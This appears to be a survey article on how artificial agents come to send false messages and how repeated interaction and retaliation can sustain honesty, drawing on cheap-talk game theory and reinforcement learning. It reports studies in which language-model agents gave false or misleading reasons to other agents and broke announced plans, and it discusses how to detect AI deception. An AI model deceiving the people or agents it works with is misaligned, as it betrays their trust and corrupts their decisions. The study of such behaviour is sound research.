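# Deception and Retaliation in Repeated Communication Among Artificial Agents

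## What it means for an agent to deceive and to retaliate

An artificial agent is a computer program that uses information about its situation to choose actions that further an objective. Such agents increasingly exchange messages to divide up work, negotiate for the people who use them, or share what they have observed. An agent can sometimes gain by sending a false message when their objectives differ, but if they deal with each other repeatedly, the agent that acted on the message can respond. Most of the theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial, error and reward.

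Many agents now run on large language models and can mislead without being told to. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees leave the staffing of a project to their personal agents. Two of the employees have told colleagues in confidence that they avoid working with a third, after repeated harassment. Only one of the two can avoid the pairing, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. Among agents running on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 135 pursued their employee's wish, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed a better fit for the other task, despite contrary evidence in their own messages. Others cited a true consideration as if it were the deciding reason.

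### Senders, receivers and rewards

The basic model has a sender, which knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver, which chooses an action after hearing the sender's message. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) writes the sender's private information as a state θ, the message as m and the receiver's action as y. After hearing m, the receiver holds a belief μ(θ | m), which assigns a probability to each possible state. A rational receiver picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. One agent can play both roles, sending its own message and acting on its partner's.

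In cheap talk, the payoffs depend on θ and y but not on m. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes such messages as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. They can still affect payoffs by influencing the receiver's action. Cheap talk differs from Bayesian persuasion, which *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains as a setting where the sender publicly commits in advance to a rule for disclosing what it knows. A cheap-talk sender makes no such commitment and can choose its message after seeing the facts.

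Reinforcement learning describes how an agent acquires its behaviour. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written δ in game theory and often γ in machine learning, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent gives to the next round's reward relative to this round's. Rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … are therefore worth r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + … in total. A reward of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9 and 6 when δ is 0.5.

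The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) explains that the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, so the guarantees that hold for a single learner no longer apply.

Repetition also gives each agent a record of its partner's conduct. Trust is an agent's readiness, given that record, to act on the partner's messages or to work without checking. Reciprocity is a policy of cooperating with agents that have cooperated and retaliating against those that have not.

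### False reports and false promises

A false message misstates either a fact the sender knows or an action the sender intends to take. The difference matters because the fact is settled before the sender speaks, but the sender can still carry out a promise it did not intend to keep, sometimes because the receiver believed it.

Farrell and Rabin have two tests for a promise. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once the receiver believes it, the sender has reason to carry it out. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to dine together and Susan names a restaurant. Her message passes both tests, since she has nothing to gain by sending him to the wrong place. Now suppose they share a project in which each gets 7 if both put in high effort and 6 if both put in low effort. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other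 gets 5. The promise "I will put in high effort" fails both tests, because Susan would like Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do, and she gets more by slacking whatever he does.

A speaker may have reason to keep a promise if it is believed, but also reason to make it when planning to break it. Suppose two hunters who both go after a stag get 9 each. A hunter who goes for rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a speaker who is believed does best by keeping it. But a speaker who plans to catch rabbits also wants to be believed, since that raises the payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise makes no difference. Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would still help a good deal.

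An agent may break a promise that it originally meant to keep. To distinguish this from a false promise, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, have language-model agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They count promise deception if the announcement differs from the plan, and a broken commitment if the action differs from the announcement. An agent that announces its real plan and then does something else has broken its commitment on impulse, but its announcement was not deceptive. One weakness of the method, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the plan is itself text the model generated and may not reflect the process that produced the action.

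### Deception without a demonstrable intention

That weakness is a small case of a larger problem, which is how to tell whether a program intends anything. Under the traditional definition of lying, which Park and colleagues (2023) recount in an earlier survey, *AI Deception*, a liar says what it believes to be false because it intends the listener to believe it.

One answer keeps intention in the definition of deception but infers it from the agent's choices. In Ward and colleagues' version, as summarised in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the sender would find honesty just as good as lying if the receiver were certain to make the mistake anyway. If so, the sender lied in order to cause the mistake.

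The other definition of deception does not require intention. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) borrows it from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, when X is not the case. An untrue message that does not benefit the signaller is therefore a mistake rather than deception. Biologists have to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but the designers of a trained agent can check the reward function they wrote.

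A workable behavioural definition of deception is therefore sending a false or misleading message that benefits the sender if the receiver believes it. The definition covers true statements chosen to mislead, like some of those in the staffing experiment. It excludes honest mistakes, because a sender that reports a wrong reading in good faith has not misstated what it knows.

Output that looks deceptive can still be noise. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks exactly like deceit, but the system doesn't choose the denial for its effect. Shkolnikov proposes comparing how often a system denies trades it made, which protects its gains, with how often it confesses to trades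 it never made, which doesn't. Only a system that favours the falsehood that benefits it gives evidence of deception. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, look for similar signs: the false signal becomes more likely as its value to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does.

Such baselines matter because observers read too much into behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then were slow to ask whether the apes were signing more or less at random until food arrived.

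Leaving intention out altogether invites a serious objection. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead, and that the worry about scheming AI is a worry about intentions. That seems right for predicting what a system will do in a new setting, since a behavioural finding in one game does not establish that the agent has a lasting aim it will pursue elsewhere. But the behavioural definition is enough for studying which rewards produce false messages and what happens when the other side responds, because payoffs and conduct can answer those questions.

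Lying and deceiving also differ in whether they depend on the receiver. Sobel calls a message a lie if its accepted meaning is false, regardless of how anyone interprets it, and deceptive only if it leaves the receiver with a worse belief than another available message would have. A seller's inflated claim is a lie, but it does not mislead a buyer who fully discounts it. Under Sobel's definition, nobody can deceive a receiver that ignores messages, but the behavioural definition still counts the failed attempt.

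### A running example

The following game is an illustration with invented payoffs. Two agents meet each round. Each has a fact that the other needs, each sends a report, and each then decides whether to act on the report it received. An agent gets a payoff of 3 for acting on a true report, 0 for acting on a false one, and 1 for ignoring the report. It gets 2 more if its partner believes its lie.

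| What happens in the round | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully, both believe | 3 | 3 |
| A lies, B reports truthfully, both believe | 5 | 0 |
| Both lie, both believe | 2 | 2 |
| Both ignore what they hear | 1 | 1 |

Each fact has many possible values. With only two, a receiver that knew its partner was lying could act on the other value and earn 3. With N values, and lies spread evenly over the false ones, a guess at the truth is right with probability 1/(N − 1) and earns 3/(N − 1) on average. That is less than the safe payoff of 1 when N exceeds 4, and negligible with a thousand values. The lies must be spread evenly. Sobel shows that relabelling the messages in a cheap-talk game leaves the information they carry unchanged, so an agent that always reported the true value plus one would reveal the truth to any partner that knew the rule.

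To apply Shkolnikov's comparison to this example, a researcher would remove the bonus of 2 and check whether the false reports become rarer. If they continue at the same rate, they are probably error or noise.

### Why a single round ends in babbling

Cheap talk can work in a single round when interests align. In an example of Farrell and Rabin's, a firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and does not know whether Sally's ability is high or low. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. If one payoff is changed so that a low-ability Sally also prefers the demanding job, she would claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In intermediate cases, where a sender wants to exaggerate only slightly, vague messages can still convey some information.

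The running example has no such middle ground. Let p be the probability that the receiver acts on the report and q the probability that the report is true. Lying earns the sender 2p more than honesty, so if p is above 0, the sender always lies and q is 0. Acting on the report earns the receiver 3q and ignoring it earns 1, so acting makes sense only if q is at least 1/3. Since q can't be both 0 and at least 1/3, the only consistent outcome is p = 0. Both agents then ignore what they hear and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were honest and believed each other.

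Game theorists call an outcome babbling when messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. Babbling is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. A sender loses nothing by talking at random when nobody listens, and receivers have no reason to listen to random messages. In the running example, a sender could tell the truth up to a third of the time without making it worthwhile for the receiver to believe the messages. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) lists cases in which no informative equilibrium exists, including games where the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth.

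This result is about agents that pursue only their payoffs and expect others to do the same. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than the theory suggests.

### Disbelief, lying back and penalties

If the agents will meet again, the victim of a lie can retaliate, which means responding in a way that leaves the deceiver worse off than continued cooperation would.

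The mildest form of retaliation is disbelief, in which the victim ignores the deceiver's messages. This protects the victim, who gets 1 by ignoring a false report and 0 by believing it, but it is a weak punishment. If B ignores A's messages but keeps reporting truthfully, A loses the bonus and falls from 5 to 3, which is what A would have earned by being honest. To push A lower, B must also stop reporting truthfully. Once B's reports are worthless and A ignores them too, both get 1.

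Lying back means sending the deceiver false messages in return. If B ignores A's reports and lies while A still believes, A gets 0 and B gets 3 (1 for ignoring and 2 for the believed lie). Once A stops listening, both get 1. Lying back also carries a risk that disbelief does not, because a third agent that sees only B's false report cannot tell a reprisal from an ordinary lie.

A penalty lowers the deceiver's reward through an action outside the message channel, such as a fine or the withdrawal of some other benefit, so the victim can punish the lie and still keep the conversation going. In the running example, any penalty above 2 leaves a successful liar with less than the reward of 3 for honesty, provided the victim identifies the lie and imposes the penalty. Imposing it may also reduce the victim's own reward.

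## When the threat of punishment makes honesty pay

Two agents that play the running example once end up ignoring each other and earn 1 each. If they expect to meet again, each can make its future honesty depend on the other's past honesty. The simplest way is to report truthfully and believe the partner until a lie is discovered, then babble forever. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, associate this strategy with the proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me." Game theorists call it a grim trigger because one offence leads to a punishment that never ends.

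### What a lie costs when it ends the conversation

Suppose both agents follow the grim trigger and every lie comes to light before the next round. An agent that stays honest earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that lies earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as lying when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the threat deters lying when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, honesty yields 30 and a lie yields 14. At δ = 0.4, honesty yields 5 and a lie yields about 5.7, so the agent lies.

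The threat is credible in the sense that neither agent would gain by abandoning it alone, since babbling is already an equilibrium of the single round. A pair of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history of play, including those in which an agent has lied, neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The grim trigger is such an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

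The threat of punishment can sustain many arrangements besides honesty. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets more than the minimum the other could force on it. In the running example that minimum is 1, because an agent can always ignore what it hears. Both agents get more than this if they are honest in every round, but also if A lies in every fourth round and B acts on the lie anyway. In the second arrangement A averages 3.5 and B averages 2.25, and B accepts this because objecting would lead to babbling. Babbling from the start is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that patient agents can be honest with each other, but gives no reason to expect that they will be.

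The threat of punishment also works only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they do know, a lie in that round can't be punished, so each lies and neither listens. They will do this whatever happened earlier, so a lie in the round before can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For this reason, δ often stands for the chance that the agents will meet again as well as for their patience. A δ of 1/2 then means that the relationship has an even chance of ending after each round. In the running example, that δ is just high enough to keep the agents honest.

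### Missed lies and shorter punishments

A victim that can see its own reward learns of a lie at once in the running example, because it earns 0 from the report instead of 3. Elsewhere rewards may arrive late, or depend on so much else that a bad result proves nothing. Let q be the probability that a lie comes to light, and suppose that both agents then know it. The lie still gains 2 now, but the loss of 2 in every later round follows only with probability q. Lying doesn't pay if

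2 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ), which means q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

Catching about 11% of lies is enough to deter lying when the discount factor δ is 0.9, and about 1% is enough when δ is 0.99. When δ is 0.6, about two-thirds of lies must be caught. The sender also has to know roughly what q, the chance of being caught, is. A sender that underestimates q will lie and bring on the punishment that was meant to deter it.

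Babbling for ever also costs the victim 2 a round, so a shorter punishment would be better if it still deterred. Suppose the agents babble for T rounds after a lie and then go back to being honest. With certain detection, the lie gains 2 and costs 2 in each of the next T rounds, so the condition is

δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment is never enough to deter a lie, because the liar loses only as much as it gained, and a later loss counts for less. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, two rounds are more than enough, since the discounted losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times the gain. If lies are detected only with probability q, the losses must add up to at least 1/q times the gain, so the punishment may need to last longer.

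| Probability that a lie comes to light (δ = 0.9) | Shortest punishment that deters lying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 3 rounds |
| 0.25 | 6 rounds |
| 0.15 | 13 rounds |
| 0.12 | 25 rounds |
| below 0.11 | no length is enough |

Very long punishments are therefore needed only when detection barely works. The calculation leaves out honest mistakes, which are a strong reason to keep punishments short. If each agent misreads its fact once in a hundred rounds, and its partner can't tell the error from a lie, the grim trigger ends cooperation for good after about 50 rounds on average.

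### Testing reports in bulk

A receiver may never learn whether a particular message was true, but it may still know how often each fact should occur. For example, a receiver that knows some projects are bad can tell that an adviser that praises every project is sometimes lying.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, build an equilibrium on this idea. In their example, the state is L or R with equal chance in each round, and the receiver chooses l or r. The receiver averages 1.5 if its action always matches the state and 1 if it always plays r. The sender gets 2 whenever the receiver plays r. When the receiver plays l, the sender gets 1 if the state is R and c if the state is L, where c lies between 1 and 2. Since the sender prefers r in both states, a single round ends in babbling, where the sender's message carries no information and the receiver always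 plays r.

Over many rounds, the receiver can limit how often it follows each report. It divides play into blocks of 2N rounds and follows the reports until the sender has named one of the states more than N times. For the rest of the block, it ignores the reports and repeats the action that the sender has called for less often. The sender therefore has little influence over how often the receiver plays l, but it can influence when. Each l lowers the sender's earnings by 2 − c in state L and by 1 in state R. Because 2 − c is less than 1, the sender does best to use its L reports in rounds when the state really is L. With c = 1.5, the sender earns about 1.75 a round by reporting honestly and about 1.63 by always reporting R.

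Discounting complicates this slightly, because an impatient sender would like to use up its R reports early in the block. Renault and colleagues address this by making the block long and taking δ so close to 1 that no single block matters much. The sender's best reply is then to tell the truth most of the time. The receiver is also tempted to deviate, by using honest reports in a way that wasn't agreed. If it does, both sides babble forever and the receiver's payoff drops from about 1.5 a round to 1.

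The general theorem behind the example holds for patient players under two main conditions, even if each state depends on the one before. The receiver must earn at least what it would get from babbling, and truth-telling must be at least as good for the sender as any other way of reporting that produces the same overall frequencies of reports.

Biologists long held that signals between animals with conflicting interests must be costly to be reliable. Others had modelled cost-free signals that repetition keeps honest, but Rich and Zollman (2015) point out in *Honesty through repeated interactions* that those models assumed the receiver later learns whether the signal was true, which a bird feeding its chick does not. In Rich and Zollman's model, the parent sees only how often the chick begs, and it feeds a begging chick as long as the rate stays within a cap. Food is worth more to a hungry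 chick than to a healthy one, so the chick begs when healthy only if the cap allows more begging than it needs when hungry. If chicks are hungry 30% of the time and the cap is 30%, begging is honest even though it costs the chick nothing. With a cap of 50%, the chick also begs about 29% of the times when it is healthy. With a cap of 20%, it stays silent a third of the times when it is hungry. The parent therefore has to know the true rate of hunger and enforce the cap. Reed warblers apparently don't enforce such a cap, since cuckoo chicks get more food from them by begging faster than a warbler chick would.

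Wild baboons use signals that take little effort and are fairly reliable. *Strategic Use of Affiliative Vocalizations by Wild Female Baboons* (Silk, Seyfarth and Cheney, 2016) analysed 12,263 approaches among 64 females of one group in Botswana. The approaching female gave a quiet grunt 28% of the time, and females that stayed silent were eight times more likely to turn aggressive. Grunts were rarer between mothers and daughters, who had less need of reassurance. We would expect this pattern if repeated interactions keep grunts honest, but Silk and colleagues did not test whether a female that grunts and then attacks loses her credibility.

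A major weakness of quotas is that a sender can swap true reports for false ones in equal numbers. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) examines when such swaps benefit the sender. In one example, 30% of a seller's used cars are good, and a buyer will take a car if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller would like to promise to pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, so that 60% of the cars pass and buyers accept them. But buyers can observe only the share of cars that pass. The seller gets 2 for any car it sells, 1 for a good car it keeps and 0 for a bad car it keeps. If it fails a good car and passes a bad one instead, it raises its payoff on the pair from 2 to 3 without changing the pass rate. Buyers foresee this, so the seller can't convey any useful information.

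Lin and Liu then replace the seller with a school that grades its students for employers. The proportions are the same, but the school gets 2 for placing a good student and 1 for placing a weak one. Swapping the grades of a good student and a weak one would now lower the school's payoff on the pair from 2 to 1, so the grades are credible. Credibility depends on whether the sender's incentive to be believed grows or shrinks as the news gets better.

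In the running example, no test of frequencies can catch A's lies. Suppose each fact has a thousand equally likely values and A always reports a random value other than the true one. Over time its reports are spread as evenly as honest ones, but every one is false, and A earns 5 a round instead of 3 for as long as B believes it. B therefore has to find out about individual lies, so the condition on q applies again.

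### When both sides would rather forgive

A serious objection to the grim trigger is that both agents would do better to abandon the punishment. Once A has lied, babbling would give each agent 1 a round, while a return to honesty would give each 3. Since they can talk, they have good reason to agree to forget the lie. If A can foresee this, the threat doesn't deter it from lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare the agents to a child who fibs and a parent who doesn't really want to stop believing the child for ever.

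Their test of whether a threat survives this objection is weak renegotiation-proofness. An equilibrium passes if its strategies never lead to a situation that is strictly worse for both players than another situation the same strategies could produce. The grim trigger fails because both players prefer the honest phase to the babbling phase.

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that when one player only sends messages and the other only acts, no renegotiation-proof equilibrium gets the receiver close to its best payoff, which is what it would earn by believing a sender that always tells the truth. The result has two main assumptions. The receiver must have a single best action in each state, and a different one for each. With positive probability, the sender must also prefer the receiver to act as if the state were something else. Under these assumptions, the receiver's payoff falls short of its maximum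 by at least some fixed amount, regardless of how patient the players are.

In the proof, a punishment must meet two requirements. It must leave the receiver at least as well off as cooperation did, or both sides would agree to cancel it. It must also hold the sender to no more than its cooperative payoff, even when the sender acts in its own best interest. If cooperation gives the receiver its maximum payoff, the punishment must do so too, which is possible only if the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it. But a sender that is always believed can lie and earn more than it did by being honest. So no punishment can meet both requirements, and because payoffs change smoothly, the same is true when cooperation gives the receiver a payoff sufficiently close to the maximum.

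In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better in any one round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Cooperation can survive renegotiation in this game because a player that has defected can make amends by cooperating while its victim defects. The victim earns more during the amends than it would from ordinary cooperation, so it has no reason to skip them. In one-way cheap talk, an honest sender already gives the receiver everything it could want, so the sender has nothing more to offer as amends.

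The receiver can still do fairly well by sharing some of the gains. In an example from Kivinen and Kuzmics, an official answers a politician's yes-or-no questions. The politician gets 1 for an action that matches the truth and 0 otherwise, while the official gets 1 whenever the politician acts as if the answer were "yes". Suppose the true answer is "no" two-thirds of the time. The politician gets 2/3 if the official babbles, and would get 1 if the official always answered honestly and the politician always followed the answers. Among efficient outcomes, the politician's renegotiation-proof payoffs lie between 2/3 and 5/6.

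To get close to 5/6, the politician follows the official's honest answers about three-quarters of the time and otherwise does what the official wants, whatever the answer. The official then earns about 1/2, compared with 1/3 if the politician always followed the answers. After a lie, the politician follows the answers only half the time and otherwise acts as if the answer were no. As long as the official answers honestly during the punishment, the politician still gets 5/6, so it has no reason to stop punishing. The official can't get more than 1/2 by lying.

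A larger conflict of interest can reduce the politician's gain from communication, but doesn't eliminate it. When the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the official always wants an action that is higher than the politician's ideal by a fixed bias, the politician's best renegotiation-proof payoff falls as the bias grows. But even as the bias grows without limit, the politician's average squared error stays around 0.017, compared with 0.083 under babbling, where the official's messages carry no information.

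The theorem does not carry over directly to the running example, in which each agent is both sender and receiver, because there a liar can compensate the agent it deceived. In this respect, two-way exchange is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to advice. Suppose that in the round after A lies, A knowingly acts on a false report from B, and B ignores whatever A sends. A gets 0 and B gets 3, exactly what B earns from cooperation, so B gains nothing by ending the punishment early. If A refuses, it earns 1 and has to make the same amends a round later. A gains 2 by lying and loses 3 in the next round, so the arrangement deters lying when δ is at least 2/3.

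A one-way receiver can also sustain honesty if punishing the sender doesn't lower its own payoff. Kivinen and Kuzmics give a game in which the receiver has two equally good actions in each state, one of which can hurt the sender badly. The receiver switches to the harmful action after a lie, and full honesty survives renegotiation. A fine that the receiver could impose at no loss to itself would have the same effect.

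The objection assumes that the players can change their minds. A program whose designer has fixed its policy will keep babbling no matter how much both sides would gain by stopping, so the grim trigger works for it as originally described. The objection applies more to an agent that can rethink its strategy during a conversation. The main theorem also holds under the realistic assumption that players can't see each other's strategies, as long as both know the true state, the message and the action after each round.

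An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that honesty has to be paid for. *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020) studied a repeated game in which honest reporting was an equilibrium. People typically reveal more than the theory predicts in single-round experiments, but here the outcomes looked more like babbling because the players failed to settle how to divide the gains from sharing information. When they could coordinate on paying the sender an "information rent", they became honest. The share that the politician leaves to the official is a rent of the same kind.

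### Senders that mind lying

All of this assumes that sending a false message carries no direct penalty. A sender might instead lose a little whenever it says something untrue, whether or not anyone believes it. Economists call this loss a lying cost and usually attribute it to a person's conscience. In a trained agent, it could be a penalty in the reward for each false message.

In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), the sender can't reveal everything when lying carries no penalty, but any penalty, however small, can restore full revelation. The messages themselves aren't honest. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the sender exaggerates without limit, and the receiver learns the truth by seeing through the exaggeration. This exaggeration greatly reduces the sender's payoff.

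Receivers usually don't know how much a sender minds lying, so they judge it by its record. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient sender that advises a long series of receivers. Each receiver acts once, after seeing every past message and whether it was true. The state is high with a probability p below one-half. The sender earns 1 whenever a receiver takes the high action, and loses its private lying cost c whenever its message is false. If every possible cost is below 1, every type of sender would lie to a receiver that believed it.

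If everyone knew c, the most the sender could average would be p, which is what it gets by always telling the truth. Secrecy raises this for every kind of sender except the one with the highest possible cost, c₁. A very patient sender with cost c can get close to

p × [1 + (c₁ − c)/(2p + c₁(1 − 2p))].

With p = 0.3, a sender that has no cost of lying earns at most 0.3 if receivers know this. It can earn about 0.49 if they think its cost of lying might be as high as c₁ = 0.5. As c₁ approaches 1, its payoff approaches 0.6, which is what it could earn by committing in advance to a rule for what it reports, as in Bayesian persuasion.

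To get these payoffs, a sender alternates between using up its reputation and rebuilding it. In Pei's equilibrium, even the sender that minds lying most tells some lies, so one lie does not reveal that a sender minds lying less. A sender that minds less loses some of its reputation when it lies, tells the truth for a while, and lies again once receivers are nearly sure that it is the kind that minds most. This resembles building up credibility for one profitable betrayal, but it is milder because the receivers expect some lies and still find the advice worth following.

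A sender can benefit less from a reputation of this kind if receivers think the sender might be too honest. Pei calls a sender ethical if its lying cost exceeds 1, so that no lie is worth telling to a receiver who believes it. Suppose some ethical senders have costs just above 1, and receivers come to think others might have far higher costs. Senders with the lower costs can then benefit from imitating those with far higher costs, which limits how often they lie in equilibrium. A sender with no scruples then has fewer occasional liars to hide among and can earn less than before.

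Promises need a different analysis, because receivers can check whether the sender kept its word but may never know what else it could have done. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that privately learns each period whether high quality is cheap or expensive to provide. The firm announces high or low quality, and a new customer then decides whether to trust it. Customers can see whether the firm kept its past promises. They think the firm may be honest and always do what it announces, or opportunistic and do as it likes.

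A patient honest firm may not prosper. In one equilibrium, customers assume that any firm announcing high quality is an opportunist. An honest firm therefore never announces it, both honest and opportunistic firms announce and deliver low quality, and nobody trusts them. The honest firm earns 0, and its perfect record of kept promises doesn't help, because customers expected both kinds of firm to keep promises of low quality.

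A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this trap. Suppose that in 1% of periods it can provide only high quality, perhaps because an inspector is present, and in another 1% only low. An honest firm must then sometimes announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat the announcement as proof that a firm is opportunistic. Each time the firm keeps a promise that customers doubted, their opinion of it improves, and this can happen only a limited number of times before they believe its promises. If high quality is cheap half the time, Fudenberg and colleagues' formula guarantees a sufficiently patient firm an average of at least 0.46 in every equilibrium, not far below the 0.5 it would earn if customers always believed it.

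## How rewards teach agents to send false messages

Game theory assumes that players work out their best strategies from the payoffs. A learning agent instead tries different messages, records the reward that follows each, and sends more of those that brought higher rewards. If the sender and receiver are rewarded for different outcomes, this can be enough to produce false messages. The agent doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance or plan to deceive anyone.

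### From a useful channel to a deceptive one

A sender can exploit a channel only if others act on its messages, so the channel must first become useful. This is difficult because sending signals and responding to them are each useless without the other. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes an early success by Floreano and colleagues, who evolved small colonies of robots to search for food in an environment that also held indistinguishable sources of poison. Colonies that could signal visually performed significantly better.

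Once receivers rely on messages, a sender with a different reward can discover that a distortion pays. The running example shows how. Suppose each agent keeps an estimate Q of what each of its options earns, and after every round corrects the estimate for the option it chose:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Here r is the reward the agent has just received. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Condorelli and Furlan (2024) use this rule in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, a study of agents that learn to communicate by trial and error.

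Suppose A has always been truthful, and B has learned that acting on A's reports earns 3 and ignoring them earns 1. A occasionally tries something new, because a learning agent can't otherwise find out what its options are worth. In one round it sends a false report. B acts on it, and A gets a bonus of 2, which honest reports never earn. With α = 0.1, A's estimate of the bonus from lying rises from 0 to 0.2, while its estimate for honesty stays at 0. From then on A usually lies. Each false report that B acts on lowers B's estimate of what A's reports are worth by 10%.

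| Lies that B has believed | B's estimate for acting on a report | B's estimate for ignoring it | A's estimate of the bonus from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 11 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

After eleven lies, B stops acting on A's reports. A's lies now bring no reward, so its estimate of the reward for lying drifts back towards 0. But that estimate never falls below the one for honesty, which is also 0, so A has no reason to start telling the truth again. If B occasionally tests a report, it usually finds another false one and goes on ignoring A, an outcome called babbling.

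How much A gains depends on how slowly B adjusts. With a learning rate of 0.01, B would act on 110 false messages before it stopped. If B's policy no longer changed, B would keep acting on them forever.

### Vagueness when both agents learn together

Condorelli and Furlan applied this rule to the best-known model of partly conflicting interests, which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The sender sees a state θ between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses an action a. The receiver's payoff, −(a − θ)², is highest when a equals θ. The sender's payoff, −(a − θ − b)², is highest when a equals θ + b, where b is the sender's bias.

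Exact reports are not stable in this game. If the receiver believes reports and b is 0.12, a sender that sees 0.40 does best to report 0.52. A receiver that learns this will subtract 0.12, and the sender then has to exaggerate more. Vague messages can be stable. With b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for states below 0.26 and one for states above it. The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender that sees exactly 0.26 does best with an action of 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so both messages give it the same payoff. A sender that sees a lower state prefers 0.13, and one that sees a higher state prefers 0.63, so neither gains by sending the wrong message.

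Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. Seven intervals fit between 0 and 1 when b is 0.01, four when it is 0.04, and three when it is 0.08. When b reaches 0.25, only one fits, which is babbling.

Condorelli and Furlan's version has six possible states, six messages and eleven actions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and the pairs usually settled within a million rounds. They measured how informative the messages had become using normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the message identifies the state and 0 if it reveals nothing about it. Messages were fully informative only when the bias was almost zero, and became less informative as it grew. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the learners settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version. Learners that explored for longer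 came closer to the most informative outcome.

It would be hard to call any of these final messages lies, because the symbols had no meaning until the two learners gave them one. A symbol that the sender uses for every state above 0.26 comes to mean only that the state is above 0.26. When both sides keep adjusting, a conflict of interest makes the messages less informative but doesn't systematically mislead the receiver. Deception lasts only if the receiver's interpretation of the messages lags behind the sender's use of them.

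Neural networks show the same decline. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) gave the sender and the receiver targets on a circle, b degrees apart. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol, and the receiver then picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its target. Random guessing by the receiver gives both agents an average loss of 90°, so a loss below 90° is evidence that information got through. At b = 0 the agents have the same target, and at b = 180° one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

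For each of seven levels of conflict, b, Noukhovitch and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the lowest combined loss. That loss rose with b, and when b was about 120° or more, the agents transferred almost no information. Earlier work had suggested that agents trained on separate rewards couldn't learn to communicate without extra incentives.

### Information that harms the agent that sends it

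Noukhovitch and colleagues then let the sender transmit a number instead of a symbol. This reduced the combined loss, which made communication look better, but at the sender's expense when the targets were 120° or 150° apart. The receiver landed close to its own target, while the sender's loss was close to b, higher than it would have been with no channel. The receiver had learned to infer the sender's target from messages that no longer helped the sender.

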